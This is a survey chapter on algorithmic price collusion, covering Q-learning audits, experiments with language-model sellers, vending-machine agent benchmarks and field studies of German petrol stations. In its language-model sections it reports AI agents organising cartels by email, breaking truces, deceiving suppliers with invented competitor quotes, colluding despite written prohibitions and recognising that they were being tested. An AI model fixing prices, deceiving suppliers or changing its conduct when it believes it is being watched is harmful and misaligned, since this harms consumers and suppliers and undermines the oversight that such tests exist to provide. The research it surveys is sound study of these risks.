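Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have done the most thorough examination so far. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers for two million periods each in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used, and then switched learning off. The average collusion index was 0.668, so they were studying the same high prices. They also reproduced the original pattern after a forced price cut. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 pairs both sellers returned to their old behaviour, after 4.7 periods on average.

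Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then asked what else could explain the return. With both policies frozen, each of the 225 states (the possible pairs of last prices) leads to exactly one next state. Because the number of states is finite, the market must eventually revisit one, and from then on it repeats. The constant or cycling prices it settles into are called an attractor. They traced the market's route from every state and found that in 914 pairs of policies, or 89 percent, all 225 states led to the same attractor.

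In such a pair, prices return after a cut, a rise or any other disturbance because they have nowhere else to settle. The return doesn't show what caused the disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had noticed the same property in 92 percent of their sessions and took it as a sign that the programs reliably restart cooperation.

Training makes programs return to their earlier prices faster and more reliably after a forced cut, but even programs that have learned nothing usually return. Pairs of programs with random tables, which had 3.4 attractors on average, returned after 70 percent of cuts, in about 14 periods. Trained pairs returned after 99 percent of cuts, in about five periods.

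A single attractor explains why prices recover, but not why the rival's price falls first, since prices could have passed through high levels on the way back. That initial fall remains the best evidence for punishment, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tried to explain it. A seller maximizing its next-period profit would charge more when its rival does. The learned policies followed this pattern only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.18 and individual values from −0.70 to 0.84. This is not strong evidence against punishment, because a program that responded to every departure with the same low price would also show little correlation.

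The table was large enough to hold a punishment scheme. Two handwritten schemes, one that punishes for as long as the rival undercuts and one that punishes forever, fitted into the same 225 states. The learning process could have produced a clear rule of this kind, but the learned tables showed no such structure.

### Playing against strangers

When Calvano and colleagues gave each trained program a new partner, the profit gain collapsed and then largely recovered as the programs relearned. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same test with learning switched off, to isolate the effect of what each program had already learned. In 2,000 random pairings of programs from different training runs, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and about 7 percent of the new pairs charged less than the competitive price. The index was similar, at 0.138, for pairs in which both programs had been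 used to the same price.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn had found the same collapse with a list of 20 prices. They attributed it to overfitting, meaning that each program had adapted to the peculiarities of its training partner instead of learning anything general. But when they let each program see only its own last price, the high prices carried over to new partners. Such a program cannot observe its rival's last price, so punishment is an unlikely explanation for its high prices.

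The trained programs also did badly against scripted opponents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each program with a grim trigger seller that began with a high price. Within four periods, 77 percent of the programs had undercut that seller and set off its permanent punishment.

From such results, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the high prices are a convention within a pair of programs, not a strategy that either program has. The description fits, but their inference about punishment goes too far. In game theory, an equilibrium is a property of strategies taken together. Two people who have settled on a price and a way of defending it might also fail to coordinate with a stranger who is used to different signals. The rematching test shows that what the programs learn does not transfer to new partners. Determining whether it deters cheating within the original pair requires calculating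 what cheating would earn there.

### A better way to cheat

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso made this calculation in two ways. First they repeated the one-period test and confirmed the original result. The price cut was unprofitable in 946 of the 1,024 pairs, or 92 percent. On average, the cheating seller gained 0.035 at once and lost 0.208 afterwards.

But the one-period test makes the cheating program return to its old policy straight after the cut. A seller out for profit would plan for the rival's reaction and might keep deviating. If the rival's policy is frozen, a computer can find the best plan exactly by solving a standard optimisation problem with 225 states. The best plan earned 17.5 percent more discounted profit than the learned policy on average, and 93.7 percent more in the most extreme case. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing as well as they could against their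 rival, and only one pair had two such programs.

Under the narrow definition, this is the most damaging result, because a scheme is supposed to make every form of cheating unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest why the programs never find the better plan. As the programs explore less, they encounter fewer states beyond those around their usual prices. Their estimates for the other states stay rough or out of date, and nothing prompts them to revisit those states. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's beliefs are correct about everything that happens and wrong only about things that nobody tries.

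### How far the audit reaches

Calvano and colleagues could reply in several ways. First, they looked for equilibria themselves and found that in about half of their sessions, each program's strategy was a best response to the other's along the path actually played. The average loss from imperfect play on that path was 0.2 percent. They concluded that even a very smart opponent could gain little from exploiting the trained programs, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of 17.5 percent.

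Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that the two calculations measured different things. On their reading, Calvano and colleagues calculated how much a program could gain by improving a single decision and then returning to its old policy. That calculation can miss a profitable plan whose first step gains nothing by itself but leads to a state where the old policy is poor. The figures are consistent with this explanation. The average loss across all 225 states was 1.8 percent, much larger than on the usual path. With δ = 0.95, a seller who improves its decision in every period can collect up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times the gain from a single improvement, so gains of 1.8 percent each could add up to as much as 36 percent.

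Another possible reply is that the agents were not trained enough. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after a fixed number of periods and restarted the market from random prices every 10,000 periods, whereas Calvano and colleagues let each session run until the policies were stable. To check whether this mattered, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs using Calvano and colleagues' method. The one-period cut was unprofitable in all five, but the best plan still gained 10.4 percent on average. The gap shrinks with fuller training, but five pairs are too few to say how far. Repeating the calculation on a thousand pairs trained this way would do more to settle the dispute than any further test with forced price cuts.

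A third reply is that high prices largely disappeared when Calvano and colleagues made the programs short-sighted. In a later paper, they cite this, along with the programs' response to forced price cuts, as grounds for calling the collusion genuine. The audit does not address this, because it kept the discount factor at 0.95 throughout. Anyone who attributes the high prices to attractors alone would have to explain why programs that give weight to future profits settle on much higher prices than short-sighted ones.

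The audit also covers only one kind of program, in one market. Its argument about attractors depends on a finite table, and programs based on neural networks can behave differently. In a representative run by Frick, the frozen programs had two resting points, one with high prices and one near the competitive price. After a small price cut they gradually returned to the high prices, but a larger cut left them permanently at the low prices. Here the outcome did depend on what the cheating seller had done, as it would under a punishment scheme.

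Frick's evidence also has gaps. Most of the one-period price cuts were profitable, although the gains were typically around hundredths of a percent. At the end of training, 36 percent of cuts were unprofitable, slightly less than the 41 percent early on, when prices were still near the competitive level and there was little to defend. Of the cuts that were unprofitable at the end of training, 83 percent remained so when the cheating seller kept them up for five periods. Frick did not calculate the best possible plan, so nobody yet knows whether these programs would pass the test that the Q-learning programs failed.

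Researchers on both sides of the argument have reproduced the high prices, though the prices vary with the design. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept the training time fixed and increased the number of prices from 15 to 200, the collusion index fell from 0.64 to 0.23, but it stayed above zero for every number of prices they tried. The two sides disagree about deterrence. The learned policies make a brief price cut unprofitable, but a seller with a better plan could probably exploit them.

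If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, separating two programs that have learned together should lower their prices at once, because neither carries a collusive strategy to its next partner. The rematching experiment of Calvano and colleagues suggests that prices would rise again if the programs kept learning. The new pairs in that experiment returned to high prices within tens of thousands of periods, even though the researchers had switched off random exploration.

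## Language-model sellers and the meaning of "unintended"

Nobody asked for the high prices that Q-learning programs set, whatever causes them, so people often call them unintended. That word covers very different situations, and the differences matter more when the seller is a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of human writing. Such a model takes instructions in plain English, and its training text includes a good deal about cartels.

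### What the principal knew

Suppose that two pricing agents keep prices high. For either principal, this outcome is requested if the principal asked for it, for example by telling the agent to match its rival and never undercut. It is tolerated if the principal did not ask for it but noticed it and allowed it to continue. It is foreseeable if the principal did not notice it but could have expected it from what people knew at the time. It is unforeseeable if no information available at the time would have led the principal to expect it.

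"Nobody intended it" is true whether an outcome was tolerated, foreseeable or unforeseeable. A manager who sees margins double, suspects why and leaves the program running can say it as truthfully as one who had no way of knowing. Legal terms for these states of mind do not correspond exactly to the four grades of intended, tolerated, foreseeable and unforeseeable.

Published research can make a previously unforeseeable outcome foreseeable. In 2000, a retailer with a self-learning pricing program had little reason to expect it to keep prices high. Waltman and Kaymak's 2008 experiment was an early warning, but its programs set quantities rather than prices, and few retailers would have come across it. After Calvano and colleagues published their results in 2020, a large firm with staff economists could hardly claim to be surprised if two Q-learning programs kept prices high.

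A software company, which can simulate a market before it sells a pricing tool, could have foreseen more than a corner shop that has no way to run such a simulation. How much a principal could have foreseen also depends on how closely the warning fits the case. The 2020 results concerned an algorithm that needs hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, so a firm that let a language model set its prices in 2023 could reasonably have thought the results did not apply.

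### Two sellers told to earn a profit

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models in charge of both firms in the duopoly that Calvano and colleagues had used. They first tested five models as monopolists, reasoning that a model that couldn't find the best price alone would be no use against a rival. Only OpenAI's GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its trials. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused the task in two of its three trials, writing in one refusal that its advice might "manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers".

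The main experiment therefore used GPT-4, in runs of 300 periods. In every period, each agent received its instruction, its unit cost, a price ceiling above which no customer would buy, and the prices from the last 100 periods with its own sales and profits. Because a language model retains nothing between calls, the researchers also had each agent write down its plans and insights, and returned them to it in the following period. The agents were not given the demand formula, were not told that their rival was a program, and could communicate only through their prices.

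The instruction, or prompt, told the agent that its "TOP PRIORITY" was "to set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run". Two versions of the prompt continued differently:

- The profit prompt told the agent to explore many strategies, "keeping in mind your primary goal of maximizing profit", and to avoid actions that undermine profitability.
- The volume prompt also told it to explore, including with risky or aggressive options, and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

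Neither version mentioned cooperation, retaliation or price wars. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times, with the same prompt for both firms, and averaged the results over the last 50 periods. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level of 1.473. With the volume prompt, the average price was 1.689, the collusion index was about 0.48 and the profit gain was about 0.55. The profit prompt led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.925, and to profits close to the monopoly level.

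The volume prompt might have lowered prices by giving agents a fact that the others lacked. To check, Fish and colleagues asked new agents with each prompt whether undercutting a competitor usually leads to selling more. All 20 answers under each prompt were yes. The sentence in the volume prompt therefore made a large difference to what customers paid, even though it told the agents nothing new.

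Prompt wording mattered in auctions too. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item they valued equally. Each bidder's average profit was 11.5 percent of the item's value when the prompt included the statement that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6 percent when it included the statement that higher bids win more often. Both statements are true, and a user could easily include either one without thinking about competition.

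Wording can also fail to have the effect a user would expect. Q-learning programs with a low discount factor set almost competitive prices, so Fish and colleagues tried stating in the volume prompt that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price was 1.685, almost the same as before, and the agents expressed worry about price wars in their notes 1.8 times as often. The researchers speculate that any mention of the future, even to play it down, made the agents write more about it. However, the prompt did not specify how strongly to discount later profit, and a seller with a discount factor of 0.95 also prefers early profit but can still sustain the monopoly price.

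Both firms still charged more than the competitive price when one agent had the profit prompt and the other had the volume prompt. The agent with the volume prompt charged less and earned more. Prices also stayed high with a better model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a reasoning model released two months earlier, using the profit prompt for both firms. The average price was 1.79 and the profit gain was about 0.43. Profits were lower than with GPT-4 and the same prompt, but customers still paid about 20 percent more than under competition.

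### What the agents' notes reveal

The agents' notes give some idea of why prices stayed high. Of the 88,419 sentences in their plans from the main experiment, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60 percent of these came from agents with the profit prompt.

An agent's written reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues tested whether such sentences affect prices. They returned finished runs to an early period, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the agents charged 0.039 more on average than they originally had. Sentences about undercutting, inserted in the same way, lowered prices by 0.038. Erasing the insights cannot explain both changes, because they go in opposite directions. The effect is modest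 compared with the monopoly margin of 0.925, but it shows that the agents' written plans influence their prices.

Fish and colleagues also looked for punishment in the prices themselves. They estimate that when a rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent with the profit prompt cut its own by about 0.010 in the next period, and an agent with the volume prompt by about 0.002. They consider this consistent with a reward-punishment scheme, but it is weak evidence for one. A seller that cared only about the current round would charge 1.662 against a rival at 1.925 and 1.473 against a rival at 1.473, so it would match roughly 42 percent of a rival's price cut. The agents responded much less than that, even allowing for responses that built up over several periods. Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" in the broad sense, for high prices that learning algorithms produce without human design.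 Their results clearly meet that definition, but it is still an open question whether the agents deter each other from cheating.

Under the four grades, a merchant whose agent behaved like this did not request high prices, because the prompts gave profit as the only goal. Reading the agent's notes might have given the merchant enough knowledge to count as tolerating high prices, but only about one sentence in 370 mentioned a price war. Asking the model would not have helped either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not. Several merchants could each receive that assurance, act in good faith and still end up with prices that harm their customers.

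The outcome was close to unforeseeable for a firm that adopted a language model before the first version of the paper appeared in January 2024. Since then it has been foreseeable, at least for firms large enough to follow such research. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have all adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, according to Fish and colleagues. Enforcers are unlikely to accept ignorance as an excuse. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, said in a May 2026 speech quoted in the paper that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

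### Different models in the same market

Competing firms may well buy their agents from different suppliers. Lee put four sellers in one market and gave each a model from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. All were the cheapest versions, with reasoning switched off or at its minimum. The prompt read, "Your goal is to maximize the firm's cumulative profit over the long run." It also listed the number of firms, the unit cost and the permitted prices, from 0 to 5, and stated that the game would last an unknown number of rounds. The agents saw the last 20 rounds and their own short notes but could not communicate.

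Lee tested eleven combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 periods each, and measured the last 50 periods. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. In the table, a run counts as settled if prices had almost stopped changing. Consumer surplus is the value customers get from their purchases beyond what they pay. It is scaled so that 0 is the monopoly outcome and 1 is the competitive one.

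| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 | 0.32 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 | 0.15 |
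| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 | 0.69 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 | 0.85 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 | 0.91 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 | 0.94 |

In 14 of the four GPT sellers' 20 runs, prices drifted far above the monopoly level, where sellers and customers both lose. The sellers' negative profit gain therefore does not mean that they competed. Their plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to the other sellers' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last.

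Gemini and Claude behaved more consistently. In every run, every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices usually fell for about 30 periods and then held steady. In four of the all-Gemini runs, all four sellers stayed at 3.00 throughout, each earning less than half the competitive profit, and they described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

Gemini's prices start highest and stop falling at the highest level, so it tends to raise prices in the markets it joins. Two Gemini sellers raised the profit gain of a DeepSeek market from 0.24 to 0.73. Mixing all four models had the opposite effect, and half of those runs ended near the competitive price. Each market had 20 runs. After Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, only the fall in the fully mixed market remained statistically significant, and only on one of two tests.

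The sellers that kept prices up gained less from it than some of their rivals. In the market shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That six-cent difference gave DeepSeek a profit gain of 0.87 and Gemini only 0.59. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. An investigator who identified the firm that led prices up would therefore see that it profited less than its followers.

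Gemini's disadvantage lasted because it seldom responded when undercut. After period 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini agent, the agent lowered its price in the next period only 22 percent of the time. Claude agents did so only 18 percent of the time. Yet according to Lee, a seller that dropped to 1.50 while the other three stayed at the monopoly price would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. So prices in these markets stayed high with little visible punishment, mostly because rivals undercut by only a few cents.

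These results make high prices more foreseeable in general but not in a particular case. Five of the all-DeepSeek runs ended near the monopoly profit and ten near the competitive one, although the runs differed only by chance. A merchant may also not know which models its competitors use. Lee expects the ranking of the models to change as new versions appear, so a firm could not rely on the current ranking for long.

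### Sellers that can write to each other

Lee's agents had no information except their prices. Agents in real businesses often have email, and experiments that let agents message each other have produced traditional cartels.

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a model starts with $500 and has a year "to make as much money as it can". The models can email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The goal does not include agreeing on prices.

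In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel anyway. The website Claude World reports that it persuaded all three of its rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. When the water price rose, Claude wrote "My pricing coordination worked!", according to the news site Futurism. Later Claude models varied a good deal. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) found that Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less than its predecessors.

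Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In other business simulations run by Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to collude. Fable 5 also had more opportunities to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but a larger share of its emails also concerned coordination.

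Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games that summer. At one point it noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It still later proposed minimum prices and a division of products among the sellers. It also broke 11 truces, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, a Chinese model. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, a common form of cheating in cartels.

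By September the pattern had changed. Andon Labs found that none of the three models in the arena colluded over four games, and that Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. All three did deceive their suppliers, for instance by inventing quotes from competitors. The tests differ in which models compete, so they do not isolate the effect of any one model. Still, collusion fell from six games out of six to none of four between successive versions with the same goal, which suggests that a model's training matters a great deal.

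Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simpler experiment, in which three to eight agents sold the same goods and paid the same wholesale cost. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that a price war would hurt everyone's margins. By the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic describes each agent only as "individually profit-maximizing" and does not give the prompt's wording or the share of runs in which the agents colluded.

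Without the channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but identical prices alone do not establish it. Sellers with identical goods and costs would also charge the same price, close to cost, if they competed hard. Anthropic does not report the prices needed to tell collusion from competition.

One recent result makes all such simulations harder to interpret. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 realised during the vending test that it was being tested and recalled details of the paper about the test. It suspected that customer complaints were exam questions and that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. A model that believes it is being tested might avoid price-fixing because it expects an examiner to be watching, or might fix prices because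 it believes no real customer will pay them.

### How language models differ from Q-learning programs

The most practical difference is that the language models needed far fewer periods than the Q-learning programs, which took hundreds of thousands. In the duopoly, the language models needed at most 300, which is less than two weeks of hourly pricing. In Lee's markets, most runs that settled did so within about 30. This speed removes the objection that high prices would arrive too late to be worth having. The language models also started with little more than their unit cost and a very high price ceiling, which weakens the objection that researchers have to know the demand formula to set the programs up.

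Language models also start with ideas that a Q-learning program would have to discover by accident. Their training text can supply much of the common understanding that, as Farrell noted, repeated-game theory assumes. The agent in Anthropic's experiment warned of a price war in the first round, before it had experienced one. Fish and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows which training documents cause this behaviour. They add that academic papers and antitrust cases about collusion may become training text, so prosecuting algorithmic cartels could make later models more likely to form them.

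A shared model can also give agents a common starting point. Trained Q-learning programs lost most of their high prices when they met a new partner. Lee's agents began every run with no shared history, yet four Gemini agents would all open at 3.00. Anthropic attributes such behaviour to a general lack of variety among copies of a model. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of their code. But similarity does not always help sellers. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

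Finally, language models can state reasons, which a table of numbers cannot. This gives a principal a chance to notice what is happening, but the words are an unreliable guide to the prices. Lee counted how often each model's notes contained a form of the word "collude" or "collusion":

| Model | Notes that mention collusion | Profit gain when all four sellers use it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 34% | 0.24 |
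| Gemini | 23% | 0.72 |
| Claude | 21% | 0.79 |
| GPT | 0.1% | −0.15 |

DeepSeek agents mentioned collusion most often but kept prices much lower than Gemini or Claude agents did. They described their prices as tacit collusion even in runs where prices ended close to the competitive level. GPT agents hardly ever used the word "collusion", though they charged more than a monopolist would. A principal who searched the agents' notes for that word would have suspected DeepSeek and overlooked GPT. This doesn't show whether other ways of monitoring written reasoning would be more reliable.

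### Whether "maximise profit at all costs" is an instruction to collude

There is a reasonable case that an instruction to pursue long-run profit "at all costs" is a request for collusion if collusion pays best. Each seller in the standard duopoly earns about 50% more at the monopoly price than at the competitive one, so an agent that ranks its options by long-run profit alone should prefer a stable cartel to competition whenever it can get one. "At all costs" also implies that the agent should disregard considerations that might hold it back, including the law. On this view, the principal has requested whatever turns out to be most profitable, just as someone who orders the cheapest flight has requested an early departure if that is the cheapest.

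But a seller trying to maximise profit can do better than collude if it undercuts rivals who keep their prices high, at least until they react. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it, and Opus 5 repeatedly broke truces it had joined. Both actions are as plausible a way to make money as keeping to a cartel. Lee gave four models the same prompt and obtained profit gains ranging from −0.15 to 0.79. The low results suggest that the prompt was not in effect an instruction to collude.

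People who give instructions also rely on the recipient to supply some limits. Opus 5.5 supplied one when it refused to collude, although its task was to make as much money as it could. The plain instruction to maximise long-run profit is therefore best understood as leaving the method open. The model's training, which is mostly the developer's work, then largely determines the method. Adding "at all costs" removes the limits that a sensible recipient would have supplied. The instruction still doesn't mention an agreement on prices, but a principal who writes it has little reason to be surprised if one results.

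Language-model sellers may collude even when their prompts forbid it. Lin and colleagues found that two language models, each selling two products, divided the market between them without communicating. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on that experiment and compares a written prohibition in the prompt with enforcement from outside. Lee reports that outside enforcement reduced collusion, but the prohibition did not. A principal who forbids an outcome in writing and gets it anyway clearly did not request it but, given this result, could foresee that the ban might fail.

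The grade can also change while an agent is running. A merchant who gives an agent an email account and a profit target has not requested a cartel. But if the merchant later finds that the agent has emailed a proposal for a minimum price, and leaves the agent running, any cartel that follows is tolerated.

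## Evidence from petrol stations, online shops and rental housing

Researchers studying real markets usually see little more than prices, whereas in a simulation they choose the algorithm, know every seller's costs and can run the same market a thousand times. To show that learning programs raised prices in a real market, they would need to know which sellers use the software and when they started. They would also have to show that those sellers would otherwise have priced like sellers without it, that prices rose because competition weakened, and that the software learned to price this way instead of following a rule that someone wrote.

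No field study has done all of this. Vendors keep their algorithms secret, and firms choose whether to adopt them. Better forecasts can raise prices too. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, point out that a firm may introduce a better model of demand at the same time as a learning agent, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

### German petrol stations

The best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), covers German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Since 2013, stations there have had to report every price change to a public database. The database provides price data for researchers, and it also provides pricing software with rivals' prices almost immediately.

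Assad and colleagues' 2021 draft uses prices from 16,027 stations between January 2016 and December 2018. The researchers subtracted tax and the wholesale price at the nearest refinery to get each station's margin, which averaged 8.3 cents per litre.

The researchers could not see which stations had bought software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how soon after a rival. Stations with such a change went from six to nine price changes a day, or from responding in 64 minutes to 54. One sudden change was weak evidence of adoption, because 13,133 stations had at least one, so the researchers counted a station as an adopter only if two of the three measures changed within four weeks of each other. This gave 3,323 adopters. More than half of the adoption dates fell in the spring or summer of 2017, about when the trade press reported that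 the software had arrived.

A simple comparison of adopters with other stations showed almost no effect on margins. But adopters were in denser areas and faced more competitors, and they may have differed in ways not recorded in the data. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of a brand's other stations that had adopted to predict whether a given station would, and measured how margins moved with that prediction. They used the brand because its head office can train staff and subsidise equipment, which makes adoption more likely at all its stations, whatever the local conditions. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by 0.8 cents, or about 9 percent.

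This method would mislead if brands that promoted the software also changed their pricing in other ways at the same time. As a check, Assad and colleagues used the adoption share of an unrelated brand instead and found no effect, as expected if the method is sound. Predicting adoption from local broadband quality gave similar but somewhat larger results.

The table shows the draft's main estimates. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from its standard errors.

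| Stations or markets | Change in margin (cents per litre) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter with no competitor in its postcode | 0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| Adopter with competitors | 0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Two-station market, one adopted | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Two-station market, both adopted | 3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |
| Both adopted, first six months | 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 |
| Both adopted, months 7 to 12 | 1.2 | 0.0 to 2.4 |
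| Both adopted, after a year | 3.9 | 0.4 to 7.4 |

If the software raised margins only by forecasting demand or tracking wholesale prices better, it should also raise them at stations without competitors. Assad and colleagues found no significant change in average margins at those stations and concluded that the software works by weakening competition. But their estimate for stations without competitors is so imprecise that the effect there could be as large as at stations with competitors, so the comparison is not decisive.

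The two-station markets provide stronger evidence. When only one station adopted, margins did not change significantly. When both did, the average margin rose by 3.2 cents, or 38 percent. A forecasting tool should help the first station that buys it, whereas a tool that softens competition may work only if both stations use one. However, the estimate comes from only about 100 markets where both stations adopted, and its range is wide, from roughly 10 to 66 percent.

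The estimated size of the effect has also changed between versions, though its direction has not. Assad and colleagues' 2020 draft put the increase in margins in two-station markets at 28 percent. According to Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the final version classed about 20 percent of stations as adopters, based on four signs that included how strongly prices responded to oil shocks and local weather. Average margins rose about 15 percent after adoption, and almost 40 percent in markets of two or three stations where all had adopted.

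### Whether the German software learned to do this

Most of the increase came more than a year after both stations had adopted the pricing software. Assad and colleagues take this as a sign of learning, since the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues also took a long time to reach high prices. Programs that simply failed to compete would have charged high prices from the start and perhaps lowered them later.

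But the two timescales do not match well. A station that changes its price nine times a day makes about 3,300 changes a year, whereas Q-learning needed hundreds of thousands of periods. If the German software learned to keep prices high, it did so much faster than the Q-learning programs, perhaps because vendors train it on past sales first. A delay could also have other causes, such as updates by the vendor or owners gradually coming to trust the software. Human cartels can be slow too, and Assad and colleagues cite research on vitamin cartels that took several years to raise prices.

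After both stations in a market had adopted pricing programs, the probability that one responded to the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, but they did not become more likely to follow a price rise. Assad and colleagues infer that the programs learned from each other's responses that undercutting is unprofitable, because the rival immediately matches the lower price. Quick matching deters price cuts because the station that cuts first has almost no time to win customers.

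Fast responses to rivals were also one of the signs used to identify adopters, so some of this increase may come from how adopters were defined. That would not easily explain why the change was limited to price cuts, or why it was so much larger when both stations had adopted. The evidence on undercutting is weaker. Before adoption, the station that usually charged more undercut its neighbour on about 10 percent of days. The estimated fall after both adopted was 13 percentage points, which is more than the starting rate, so it can only indicate that undercutting became rare.

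A short price-matching rule written by a programmer could have produced much the same prices. Assad and colleagues examined a published description of an algorithm from one vendor, the Danish company a2i Systems. The description cites research on reinforcement learning but doesn't mention experimenting with prices, which Q-learning depends on. A trade magazine reported that a2i's software was available in Germany from the summer of 2017, but the company told the researchers that it had never been active there. Another vendor, Kantify, advertised that its software helps to avoid price wars. A station owner who bought it for that reason could have foreseen the resulting high margins.

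The data also do not show whether two neighbouring stations used the same vendor. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software, because two programs that reach high prices independently pose a different problem from one program that advises both stations.

A 2026 study by economists at Brazil's competition authority had better information about adoption, because it could compare stations that used a specific product, Aprix, with stations that did not. It found modestly higher prices at the Aprix stations and a risk of coordination, according to Truth on the Market's *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (2026). The economists warned that the difference "does not imply causality", since other factors could affect prices at those stations. Researchers still have to explain why those stations chose the software.

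Firms can also stop using pricing software. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could set prices themselves or delegate the decision to an algorithm. Prices were higher at first among participants who could delegate. Later, people overrode the algorithm or undercut rivals who used it, which lowered prices and discouraged further adoption. The experiment found only limited evidence that the option to use an algorithm raised prices. The German study treats a station as a permanent adopter after its break, so it would miss owners who stopped using the software.

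### How speed alone can raise prices

Prices can rise without learning or collusion if one seller changes its prices faster than another. Brown and MacKay (2021), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. The faster retailers responded quickly to the slower ones' price changes. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10 percent more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30 percent more.

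The standard duopoly from the simulations shows why a difference in speed matters. If both sellers set prices at the same time, each charges 1.473. Now suppose one seller changes its price once a week, while the other responds almost at once with whatever price earns it the most at that moment. When the slow seller raises its price, the fast one raises its own by about two fifths as much. The slow seller therefore loses fewer customers than it would if its rival's price stayed fixed, which makes a higher price worthwhile.

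| | Slow seller | Fast seller |
|---|---|---|
| Price when both move together | 1.473 | 1.473 |
| Price when one reacts at once | 1.64 | 1.54 |
| Profit when both move together | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Profit when one reacts at once | 0.237 | 0.294 |

Both sellers earn more, especially the fast one, and the average buyer pays about 7 percent more. The profit gain is about 0.37, which is higher than the average for Frick's deep-learning programs, yet neither seller has learned anything or punished anyone. A researcher who saw only the prices could easily mistake this for moderate collusion.

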